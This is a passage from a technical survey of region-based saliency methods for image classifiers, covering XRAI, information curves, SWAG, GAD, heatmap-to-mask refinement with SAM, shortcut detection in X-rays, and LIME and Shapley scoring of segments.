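Overlapping segments complicate the order. Suppose a coarser segmentation also produced a region D, which contains A and 20 further pixels with a sum of 1. A still comes first, because its average is 0.10 and D's is 5/60, or 0.083. Once A is in the mask, only D's 20 new pixels count. They average 0.05, so B goes next. Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe a variant that averages over the whole mask after the addition. In the example, it gives 0.083 for adding D and 0.071 for adding B, so D would go before B. They used this variant for their published results, but note that the version in the formula can give better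 results.

### What cancels inside a region

Region C gets the same score as a patch of blank wall. A user would want this if the region's +5 and −5 values are noise. Averaging over 100 pixels makes independent errors ten times smaller, and in one published example it removes most of the stray dots from the saliency map for a photograph of a balloon.

The two halves of C could also be real evidence. For example, a segment might cover an animal's head, where the ears count strongly for "fox" and the muzzle counts equally strongly against it. The pixel map would show this conflict, with positive scores on the ears and negative ones on the muzzle, but XRAI would rank the head alongside the background. A person looking at the result could not tell a region that the classifier ignores from one where opposing evidence balances out, because summing the scores gives the same value for both.

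How much detail disappears depends on where the segment borders fall. If a border separated the ears from the muzzle, XRAI would rank the ears near the top and the muzzle near the bottom. But the borders follow colour and contrast, so XRAI could lose this distinction in a fox with a uniformly red face and keep it in a fox with a white muzzle, even if the classifier treats the two animals alike. Using six scales makes this less likely, because a small segment may contain the ears without the muzzle, and its higher average will bring it into the mask before the larger segment that contains both.

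### Performance Information Curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues also introduced a new masking test, Performance Information Curves. Like the insertion test, it starts from a blurred image and restores the sharp pixels in the order of the heatmap. At each stage, it also records how much information the picture contains. It estimates information from the size of the file after lossless compression, as a share of the original's size:

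$$\text{information} = \frac{\text{compressed size of the partly sharpened image}}{\text{compressed size of the original image}}$$

There are two versions. The accuracy curve plots the share of images that the model classifies correctly. The softmax curve plots the probability of the original label as a fraction of its probability for the full image. As with insertion, a larger area under either curve is better. These are the main results for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, on two networks:

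| Method | ResNet50-V2, softmax | ResNet50-V2, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
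| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues write under their plotted curves that XRAI "outperforms all other methods", with Grad-CAM close behind. XRAI leads on both plotted curves, softmax for Inception and accuracy for ResNet50. On the ResNet50 softmax curve, which they did not plot, Grad-CAM leads by 0.011. XRAI's leads over Grad-CAM are 0.017, 0.003 and 0.001. Without error margins, the last two are best read as ties.

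The advantage over Integrated Gradients is much larger. With the same two baselines, ranking by region raises the softmax score from 0.575 to 0.749 on ResNet50 and from 0.601 to 0.720 on Inception. Both methods start from the same pixel scores, so the gain comes from grouping the pixels into regions.

Two years later, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the noise before any pooling. They found that large gradients on irrelevant pixels often point in similar directions at successive steps of the path, so they add up instead of cancelling. Their method moves only the 10 percent of pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, which steers the path away from such areas. Wizwand's online benchmark list, *Attribution Quality Evaluation on Open Images (val)*, gives softmax-curve results from June 2021 for a ResNet on another photograph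 collection. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scores 0.694 and the guided version 0.734, while XRAI scores 0.843 with ordinary pixel scores and 0.866 with guided ones, so pooling pixels into regions helped far more on this test than improving the pixel scores did. Grad-CAM scores 0.662, so its near tie with XRAI on ImageNet doesn't hold on every collection.

### Whether the curves favour connected regions

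The size of that gain depends partly on the horizontal axis. Kapishnikov and colleagues plot performance against compressed image size instead of the area restored, because they argue that using area would heavily penalise methods that produce connected regions. A few pixels along the edges can outline a whole cat, while the same number in one patch may show only fur. Measuring compressed size removes this advantage of scattered pixels, but may replace it with a penalty. Smooth areas compress well, while isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background take up a lot of space, so an image restored from a grainy heatmap reaches a large compressed size before much of the object has been restored.

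Some of the published scores suggest that the curves respond to the shape of a heatmap as well as its faithfulness. On the ResNet50 accuracy curve, an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier scores 0.552, higher than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, both of which use it.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) provides further evidence from 11 methods on ImageNet photographs. One method, occlusion, hides 10-by-10-pixel squares and produces a blocky map. On ResNet-50 it scores lower than Integrated Gradients on the ordinary insertion test (0.248 against 0.320) but much higher on the information curve (0.624 against 0.422). Both tests restore the highest-scoring pixels first, so the reversal fits the idea that measuring information by compressed size favours blocky maps, although other differences between the tests could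 contribute. Grad-CAM has the best information-curve score (0.724) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score (0.038) and the second-worst information-curve score.

The study also found that the curves barely separated the methods on some medical images. For photographs of blood cells, all 11 methods scored between 0.497 and 0.501 on ResNet-50.

With the imagined classifier that recognises leopards by the spots on one flank, restoring a leopard-shaped segment would earn a good score because the segment includes those spots. The extra fur would add some file size but would not otherwise hurt the score. A high score therefore shows that the restored regions are enough for the classifier to reach its answer, though it may have used only a small part of them.

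Researchers continue to adapt the test. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies it to microscope slides by restoring informative patches and checking the predicted label for the whole slide. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses it for models that answer questions about images, replacing accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicts the correct answer's words. Both still measure information by compressed file size.

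### Overlap with objects and dependence on the model

XRAI outperforms Grad-CAM most clearly at locating objects. On ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn object outlines, its area under the curve is 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for Integrated Gradients with both baselines. Its average error per pixel is 0.149, lower than Grad-CAM's 0.194.

These numbers are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, and XRAI has an advantage because it takes its borders from visible edges, where people also draw outlines. Grad-CAM has to match the same outlines with a coarse grid. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that their curves can replace localisation tests because the two rank methods similarly. If the rankings do agree, that weakens the case for treating the curves as an independent test of faithfulness. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026)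 assesses the two qualities separately, with ten measures of faithfulness and six of plausibility, which it defines as agreement with clinically relevant anatomy.

XRAI can still highlight things outside the object, because its ranking contains no rule that favours objects. Kapishnikov and colleagues value this. They give the example of a husky in snow, where a practitioner would want to know that the snow ranks second. However, XRAI can only choose among segments, which are shapes already visible in the photograph.

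Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI depends on the model because Integrated Gradients does. XRAI uses the scores from Integrated Gradients, so if those change with the model, XRAI's should change too. As evidence, the researchers cite earlier work in which scores from random and trained networks were uncorrelated. They also show that with both baselines, a network trained on random labels gives scattered scores on a handwritten digit.

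The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Pooling discards information, so two models with different pixel maps can have the same XRAI map if their segment sums agree. For example, the pixels in region C might score +5 and −5 for one model and all score zero for the other. In addition, the digit example tests the pixel scores before XRAI pools them.

### SWAG and GAD

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2021), in *SWAG*, use a simpler form of pooling. They compute a guided backpropagation map, keep the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel, and average the result $M$ within each SLIC superpixel $R_i$:

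$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{p \in R_i} M_p$$

SWAG starts with 300 superpixels and needs one forward and one backward pass, which took 0.12 to 0.18 seconds per image in the SWAG paper's tests. XRAI took about 31 seconds.

Nothing cancels in this average, because every value is positive or zero. If the scores in regions A and B of the earlier example were all positive, taking absolute values would leave their averages at 0.10 and 0.06, while C would rise to 10/60, or about 0.17, and move from last place to first. SWAG therefore shows that a region contains strong evidence, but not whether that evidence supports the class or opposes it.

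Guided backpropagation is a questionable source of scores, since its output changes so little with the class being explained. Hartley and colleagues chose it because it did better on the deletion test, where lower is better. On ResNet50 it scored 0.119, against 0.190 for plain gradients and 0.210 for random noise in the same superpixels. After pooling, plain gradients did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier and scored 0.188.

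Hartley and colleagues also tried to make the superpixels themselves depend on the model. To SLIC's terms for colour and distance they added a third, the difference in saliency $d_g$:

$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

Here the weights $w$ control how much each term matters. Another version drops colour, so the borders come from the saliency map and pixel distance alone. On ImageNet with ResNet50, XRAI had a deletion score of 0.137 and ordinary SWAG 0.119. Adding saliency to the superpixels improved the score to 0.109, and dropping colour improved it further to 0.095.

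The guided backpropagation map without any superpixels did better still, at 0.074. Pooling into regions therefore made the scores worse on the deletion test, though it made them much better on the information curves. Hartley and colleagues consider comparing pixels with regions unfair because pixels are inherently more precise. They also ran a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels from a whole dataset and trains a new network on what remains. They left XRAI out of this test because it was too slow. On photographs of dogs, the new networks' accuracy fell faster with SWAG's ranking, giving an area of 0.320 against 0.435 for guided backpropagation, so regions did better again. Retraining avoids showing a network pictures unlike its training data, but it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels.

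Using more superpixels improved SWAG's deletion score, which comes from a masking test. Beyond 200 to 300 superpixels, however, SWAG became worse at locating objects, as judged against outlines drawn by people.

Gradient Artificial Distancing (GAD) reduces clutter in heatmaps without segmenting the image. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Transforming gradient-based techniques into interpretable methods*, begin with two classes, such as cat and dog. They lower the network's "dog" score for every cat picture by a fixed amount, and its "cat" score for every dog picture. They then train a copy of the network, starting from the original weights, to reproduce the altered scores. They repeat this with larger amounts to produce a series of copies that separate the classes increasingly widely. GAD computes a heatmap for the original network and each copy, and keeps only the pixels that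 have positive scores in all of them.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues use regions only to evaluate GAD. They draw the smallest convex shape around the important pixels and compare its area before and after filtering. For Integrated Gradients, GAD produced a smaller shape in at least 480 of 512 images in every setting, which is unsurprising because GAD can only remove pixels. Hiding the shape gives stronger evidence. With one network for cats and dogs, for the first of the two classes, hiding GAD's region changed the "cat" or "dog" output about 13 times as much per pixel as hiding the area GAD had discarded. Plain gradient maps showed little or no benefit.

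GAD avoids the cancellation in region C by deleting the negative half and keeping whatever part of the positive half persists, which also hides the conflict between the two. The scores in the final heatmap come from the last retrained copy, and the other networks only determine which pixels remain. The map therefore partly describes a network that nobody uses to classify images. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested GAD on five pixel-based methods and did not compare it with XRAI.

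### XRAI in later comparisons

XRAI's strong localisation on ImageNet has not carried over to every later task. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) tested how well heatmaps locate birds, scoring each method by its share of correct boxes, averaged over three levels of strictness. XRAI beat Integrated Gradients on the network VGG16, by 54.4 to 32.0, but lost to it on ResNet18, by 31.3 to 36.7, and on ResNet50, by 29.8 to 38.9. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, beat XRAI on all three networks, with scores between 57.1 and 70.6.

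Boubekki and colleagues blame segments that follow every edge. In one of their pictures, a person stands beside a car, and colour-based segmentation gives parts of the person their own segments even though the classifier has no class for people. Their method instead groups pixels by the network's internal responses. Averaging XRAI's map within these groups raised its scores on bird images by 4.9 to 9.1 points.

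They also grouped the responses across many bird pictures and found one cluster that covered heads, tails, eyes and, in one picture, a watermark. XRAI gave this cluster the highest average score whether or not the network had classified the picture correctly. XRAI may be missing what caused the errors. It is equally possible that the network used the bird's head in both cases and still misclassified some pictures, in which case XRAI would be right about which region the network used.

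XRAI did better on skin lesions. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images by measuring how much each heatmap overlapped with a hand-marked lesion, using 19 different cut-offs for what counts as highlighted. XRAI came first with 0.184, ahead of LIME (0.141), Grad-CAM (0.115) and Integrated Gradients (0.061). Its lead depended on the cut-off. XRAI beat LIME by 0.278 to 0.157 at a cut-off of 0.3, but LIME was slightly ahead at 0.7, by 0.157 to 0.148.

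The set-up may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Aksoy applied it to the network's third block of layers, which still had the weights learned from everyday photographs, rather than to the fourth, which was trained on the skin images. In any case, the comparison measures agreement with lesion outlines, and Aksoy leaves faithfulness to future work.

Medical researchers use XRAI partly because of how its maps look. *An Explainable Web-Based Diagnostic System for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) applies it to brain scans and describes it as more coherent, stable and clinically relevant than pixel-level methods. Any method that colours whole segments produces coherent maps, so their coherence is not evidence that the highlighted tissue influenced the diagnosis.

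Two broad comparisons from 2026 leave out XRAI. *Unpacking the Evaluators* covers 15 methods and *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* covers 11, and both include Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They therefore can't show whether XRAI's regions would keep their advantage on tests that don't reward connected shapes.

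## Turning heatmaps into object masks

XRAI gives every region a score. Other refinements turn the heatmap into a mask, which marks each pixel as part of the object or not and discards the scores. These masks are useful for teaching another network to outline objects. They are riskier as explanations, because a step that completes the object's shape can also remove evidence that the classifier relied on something other than the object.

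### From scores to an outline

The first step is usually to keep every pixel that scores above a threshold. The resulting mask tends to have ragged edges and miss much of the object. Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models*, found that Grad-CAM-style maps captured only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an elephant's head.

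A conditional random field can then move the edges to places where the colour changes. It gives each pixel $i$ a label $\ell_i$, either object or background, and searches for the labelling with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the cost is

$$E(\ell)=\sum_i U_i(\ell_i)+\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[\ell_i\neq\ell_j]\;w\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\theta_p^2}-\frac{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2}{2\theta_c^2}\right)$$

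The first term is low when a pixel has the label that the heatmap indicates. The second adds a penalty for each pair of pixels with different labels, and the penalty is largest when their positions $p$ are close and their colours $c$ are similar. Splitting a grey patch of elephant skin therefore adds a much larger penalty than separating grey skin from green grass.

Luo and colleagues measured the benefit with mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area inside both the mask and the true outline by the area inside either, then averages over classes. On one photograph collection, a random field raised the score from 22.9 to 25.1 percent. Blurring the thresholded mask before applying the field raised it to 28.9 percent, because a hard mask treats even doubtful boundary pixels as certain.

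To find the rest of the elephant, Luo and colleagues ran the model again. They hid the ten highest-scoring patches, computed a new map, repeated this for three rounds and added the maps together. This raised the score from 20.2 to 22.9, which was the starting point for the blurring and the random field. The extra rounds show which other parts the model responds to, whereas the random field uses only the photograph and the existing map.

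SAM can replace the random field, using the heatmap's peaks as prompt points. A point on a bird's belly is often enough for SAM to outline the whole bird.

### Learning to segment from image labels

Turning heatmaps into masks is valuable for training segmentation networks, because drawing outlines by hand takes much longer than noting that a picture contains a boat. Researchers can train a classifier on labels such as "boat", convert its heatmaps into masks, and train a segmentation network on the masks. For this purpose a mask only has to match the object, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used to recognise it.

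Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, tested how well nine explanation methods serve this purpose, using one fixed ResNet-50 classifier. Their protocol turns a map's highest-scoring pixels into foreground points and its lowest 10 percent into background points, and gives both to SAM 2, the successor to SAM. They did not retrain SAM 2. With $H$ for the area a heatmap highlights and $M$ for the SAM 2 mask, they measured

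$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \text{spill}=\frac{|H\setminus M|}{|H|}$$

On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 percent of the mask on average. LIME and SHAP, two methods that hide parts of the image, often had a spill of 30 percent or more.

The methods also highlighted different areas from one another. The areas from Grad-CAM and LIME often had an intersection over union below 0.4. When Somani and Prasad prompted SAM 2 with four different maps of the same bird, they got four clearly different masks. Each mask looks definite on its own, so a person who sees only one would have no reason to suspect that the others differ.

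Their remedy is to combine several maps, giving more weight to those that agree with the others and concentrate their heat. SAM 2 masks from the combined map reached 78.4 percent mIoU on Pascal VOC, close to the 79.4 percent of a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. The combination did not win everywhere, as these overlaps with true outlines show:

| Method | Birds | Everyday photographs | Underwater photographs |
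|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Combined map | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Somani and Prasad present these as scores for the heatmaps, but the combined map's 0.78 matches the score of the finished SAM 2 masks, so the table may report scores for the masks instead. Somani and Prasad attribute the success to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend noisy cues, rather than to the quality of the maps. They acknowledge that SAM 2 adds knowledge from its own training, so image labels are no longer the only supervision.

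Somani, Sekh and Prasad (2025), in *Explain with Confidence*, extend the weighting to include the quality of the mask that SAM 2 produces. They say the result is faithful as well as useful for segmentation, but the weighting gives little support for faithfulness. If a model answered "boat" because of a patch of water, and one method marks the water while the others mark the hull, a rule that rewards agreement and good object masks will probably give the correct map less weight.

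For segmentation, removing the water from a boat's mask would be an improvement. Somani and Prasad warn that a network trained on masks that include the water may learn to label water as "boat". They also describe a heatmap that marks only a bird's belly, which they consider faithful to the classifier but inadequate as a mask of the bird.

### Masks of brain tumours

Researchers have used such masks to explain medical diagnoses. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour, using 4,834 scans. The best network classified 96 percent of its test scans correctly. They made masks by thresholding its heatmaps, removing connected pieces smaller than 50 pixels, and closing small gaps in what remained.

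They compared the masks with the true tumours using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The average scores were 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for ScoreCAM, which weights channels by masking the image instead of using gradients. If a mask and a tumour had the same area, a score of 0.384 would mean 38.4 percent of the mask lay on the tumour.

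Even these scores are optimistic. For every test scan, Nguezet and colleagues tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile of the heatmap and kept the one that gave the best Dice score against the true mask. The chosen values ranged from 71 to 96. A hospital using the method would not have the true mask, so it could not choose the threshold this way. The network was also trained to outline tumours, in a second task that used the true masks.

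A heatmap can be faithful despite a low Dice score, since a classifier may need only part of a tumour to identify its type. But Nguezet and colleagues treat the masks as tumour outlines. They lay each mask over a brain atlas, calculate how much of it falls in each region, and pass the percentages to a language model, which writes a medical report. One report lists a 64.10 percent overlap with the anterior cingulate gyrus and possible problems with emotional regulation. Masks with such low Dice scores are far too imprecise to justify two decimal places.

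They also argue that such a mask directly reflects the regions the classifier used. That is only partly right here, because the true tumour outline helped determine where the mask ends.

### The cross on the X-ray

The same steps can hide a fault in a classifier, such as the one in the earlier example, where an X-ray classifier learned to recognise tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the image. Real classifiers have learned similar shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains and left-or-right markers in X-rays, and surgical pen marks in photographs of skin.

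Suppose the image has 225 by 225 pixels and the heatmap is faithful. The numbers are invented:

| Area | Pixels | Heat per pixel | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Tumour | 2,000 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Everything else | 48,585 | 0 | 0 |

The cross has 80 percent of the heat, and anyone looking at the map would notice it. In the brain-tumour study's procedure, even the strictest threshold, the 97th percentile, keeps at least 3 percent of the image, or about 1,500 pixels, so the mask can't contain the cross alone. The threshold whose mask best matches the true tumour keeps both the tumour and the cross, with a Dice score of 0.99. The next step deletes every piece smaller than 50 pixels, including the cross, which raises the score to 1.

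The classifier would miss a tumour on an X-ray without a cross and could report one in a healthy patient whose X-ray had a cross. But a doctor would now see a precise outline of the tumour and might conclude that the classifier had found it.

Rules that prefer large, complete or medically sensible shapes risk this failure, but other ways of making a mask may avoid it. If SAM receives only the highest peak as a prompt, it may outline the cross, which would make the fault easier to see. Even a mask that kept both the cross and the tumour would mark them equally, although each pixel of the cross had 200 times as much heat.

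### Searching for unknown shortcuts

People may not find the fault even if the map is left unrefined. Accuracy may not reveal it either, because test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026). People therefore hope to spot shortcuts in heatmaps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the shortcut to images that the model had placed in other classes, and counted the model as relying on it if the model then assigned more than 85 percent of those images to the shortcut's class. Comparison models had to stay below 10 percent.

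They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index. These are the results for dog photographs and the hospital tag, where the "ideal map" marks only the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, against the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Model that ignores the tag, against the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
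| The two models, on images without a tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but they highlight it almost as strongly when the model doesn't. The plain gradient map highlights it slightly more when the model doesn't use it. The two models differed more on hand X-rays, where plain gradients scored 0.65 for the model that used the tag and 0.56 for the one that didn't. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore a reason to test the model, for example by removing the tag, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

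The last row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The scores alone support that conclusion less strongly than the researchers suggest, since values around 0.4 mean only weak similarity by their own guide. But a user normally has just one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so even a real difference could go unnoticed. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the tester knew what to look for.

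They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user names.

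*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. Some shortcuts will still be hard for people to see on any map, though. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites work in which models predicted patients' race from medical images although human experts could see no sign of it. The paper looks for such cues by comparing a model's heatmaps for a disease with heatmaps for attributes such as sex or race.

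A large study of chest X-rays tested a related habit, which is to trust a diagnosis when the heat lies in a sensible place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network there and at sites in California and Vietnam. For each decision they calculated

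$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

An enrichment of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than chance would produce. For one network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, a correct alarm had higher enrichment than a false one 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct alarm 65 percent of the time.

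Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector never improved this figure by more than about one percentage point, and in Vietnam it made the detector worse for the same network. Chest-centred heat was associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but with fewer in Vietnam, so the rule learned at the first site predicted errors in the wrong direction at the second. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the heat's location is so little help in detecting errors because a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too. Moving stray heat onto the lungs would make right and wrong decisions look even more alike.

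*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes separate maps for shortcuts and for the real task, then tests whether intervening in the regions the maps mark changes the model's performance.

### Why one dog mask cannot answer different questions

Masks can lose information even when the classifier uses no shortcut. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that people may use a heatmap to answer different questions about the same picture. "Why husky?" is about the evidence for one class, "Why dog?" is about a group of classes, and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" is about what separates two classes.

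They classify such questions along two axes. The reference frame is whether the question compares the answer with an alternative. Granularity is whether it concerns a single class or a group. To answer a different question, a method can explain a different number. For a group, it explains the sum of the class scores. For a comparison between classes $a$ and $b$, it explains the difference $S_a-S_b$, which changes Grad-CAM's channel weights to

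$$\alpha_k^{a,b}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (S_a-S_b)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Elisha and colleagues also leave out the final ReLU here, because negative values now show evidence for the alternative.

An invented network with two channels, which classifies dogs only as huskies or Shih-tzus, shows the effect. One channel responds all over a dog's body and the other only to blue eyes. Their weights are 2 and 1 in the husky score, and 2 and 0 in the Shih-tzu score.

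| Question | Weight on body | Weight on blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 2 | 1 |
| Why dog? | 4 | 1 |
| Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the body cancels out because it supports both breeds equally, so only the eyes stay highlighted. If a refinement then extends each map to the outline of the dog, the mask is the same for all three questions and no longer shows that the eyes decided the breed.

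Elisha and colleagues test maps for such questions by hiding the highest-scoring 10 to 90 percent of pixels and tracking the probabilities of the relevant classes. For "Why car and not truck?", the car probabilities should fall and the truck probabilities should rise. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 42.6 on questions about a whole group, but only 4.5 on questions about what separates a class from the rest of its group. They conclude that group questions are easier. The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap is not very informative, but the conclusion is plausible because related classes share many features.

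### Counting heat by named segment

Segments can help without changing the heatmap. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, keep the heat where it is and use segments only to count it. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each picture, such as "eyes" or "mane". For each part $i$, they average the heat $A_p$ over all the pixels $p$ in the part's mask $M_i$:

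$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i}A_p$$

Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of each segment's average score and combine the results for many images into a segment attribution table. As in XRAI, positive and negative scores within a segment cancel in the average. Segment names make it possible to combine results across images. Watermarks in different corners all count towards the row "watermark", whereas Hinns and Martens say that SpRAy, an older method that groups similar heatmaps, would probably put them into different groups.

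They tested this on a network that tells horses from zebras, after adding watermarks to random corners of some zebra pictures. In one table, "watermark" averaged 0.0135, ahead of "mane" at 0.0051 and "hooves" at 0.0013. The watermark began to stand out when about 15 percent of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 percent, so the tables revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did.

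One network was trained on photographs of actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls, and a second on more varied settings. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three actions examined, but "person" ranked first in only one of the six tables for the two networks.

The tables depend on someone naming the right segments. For the animal pictures, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve parts and then edited the list. For the watermark test, they replaced "neck" with "watermark" themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a table can expose a shortcut someone already suspects, in pictures that contain it.

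In the X-ray example, if "cross" has its own row, its average heat is 1, far above the tumour's 0.005. If nobody names it, its heat is spread over a background of 48,625 pixels, which averages only 0.0008, so the tumour ranks first. Hinns and Martens also record each segment's total heat, which would still be 40 for the background and 10 for the tumour.

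## Hiding segments and measuring the effect

In the methods described so far, segments mostly reshape or count existing scores. They can also serve as the units of a masking test, which hides some of the segments, runs the classifier on the altered image, and scores each segment by how the output changes. The results cover only the hidden segments, which someone has to choose beforehand.

### Scoring three segments with LIME and Shapley values

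Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "elephant", and a segmentation algorithm has divided the picture into the animal's head, its body and the grass. There are eight ways to choose which segments stay visible. The probabilities here are invented:

| Visible segments | Probability of "elephant" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Head | 0.5 |
| Body | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.6 |
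| Head and grass | 0.5 |
| Body and grass | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.8 |

The grass adds nothing by itself but adds 0.2 when the body is visible. The head and body partly duplicate each other, since the body adds 0.3 to an empty picture but only 0.1 to one that already contains the head.

LIME, which dates from 2016, approximates such a table with a simple sum. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, describe how it works on images. It switches segments on and off at random, fills the hidden ones with a plain colour such as the image's average, and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered picture $z$. Let $z'_i$ be 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME then looks for the linear model $g(z') = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z'_i$ that minimises

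$$\sum_{z} \exp\left(-\frac{h(z)}{\sigma^2}\right)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $h(z)$ is the number of hidden segments. The coefficients $\beta_i$ become the segments' scores. The exponential term gives more weight to pictures that are close to the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as more segments disappear.

If all eight pictures have equal weight, the head scores 0.4, the body 0.3 and the grass 0.1. If $\sigma$ is so small that only the full picture and the three pictures with one hidden segment count, the scores become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The grass's score doubles and the head no longer scores higher than the body, although the classifier and the photograph are the same.

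Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the method brings the segments back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. With $n$ segments, and $u(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the segments in $S$ are visible, segment $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{|S|=k\\ i\notin S}}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

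The three segments of the elephant picture can be added in six orders. In three of them the grass is added before the body and contributes nothing, and in the other three it contributes 0.2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.1. The head gets 0.4 and the body 0.3, which brings the total to 0.8, the full difference between the complete picture and the blank one. These values match LIME's equal-weight scores here because none of the effects in the table involves all three segments at once, but in general the two methods give different results.

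The number of combinations doubles with every added segment, and 21 segments give more than two million. Practical methods therefore run the classifier on a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values by fitting the same kind of linear model as LIME but weighting the sampled combinations differently. Some later methods combine masking results with gradients.

### SAM segments in place of superpixels

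LIME usually starts from superpixels, but DSEG-LIME, a version by Knab and colleagues, uses SAM segments instead. It gives SAM a grid of points covering the picture, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels, and arranges the rest in a tree. A segment that lies mostly inside another becomes its child, so a car might be the parent of its doors and windscreen. Any unassigned pixels join the nearest segment. LIME first toggles only the parents. A user who wants more detail can then split the highest-scoring parents into their children and run LIME again.

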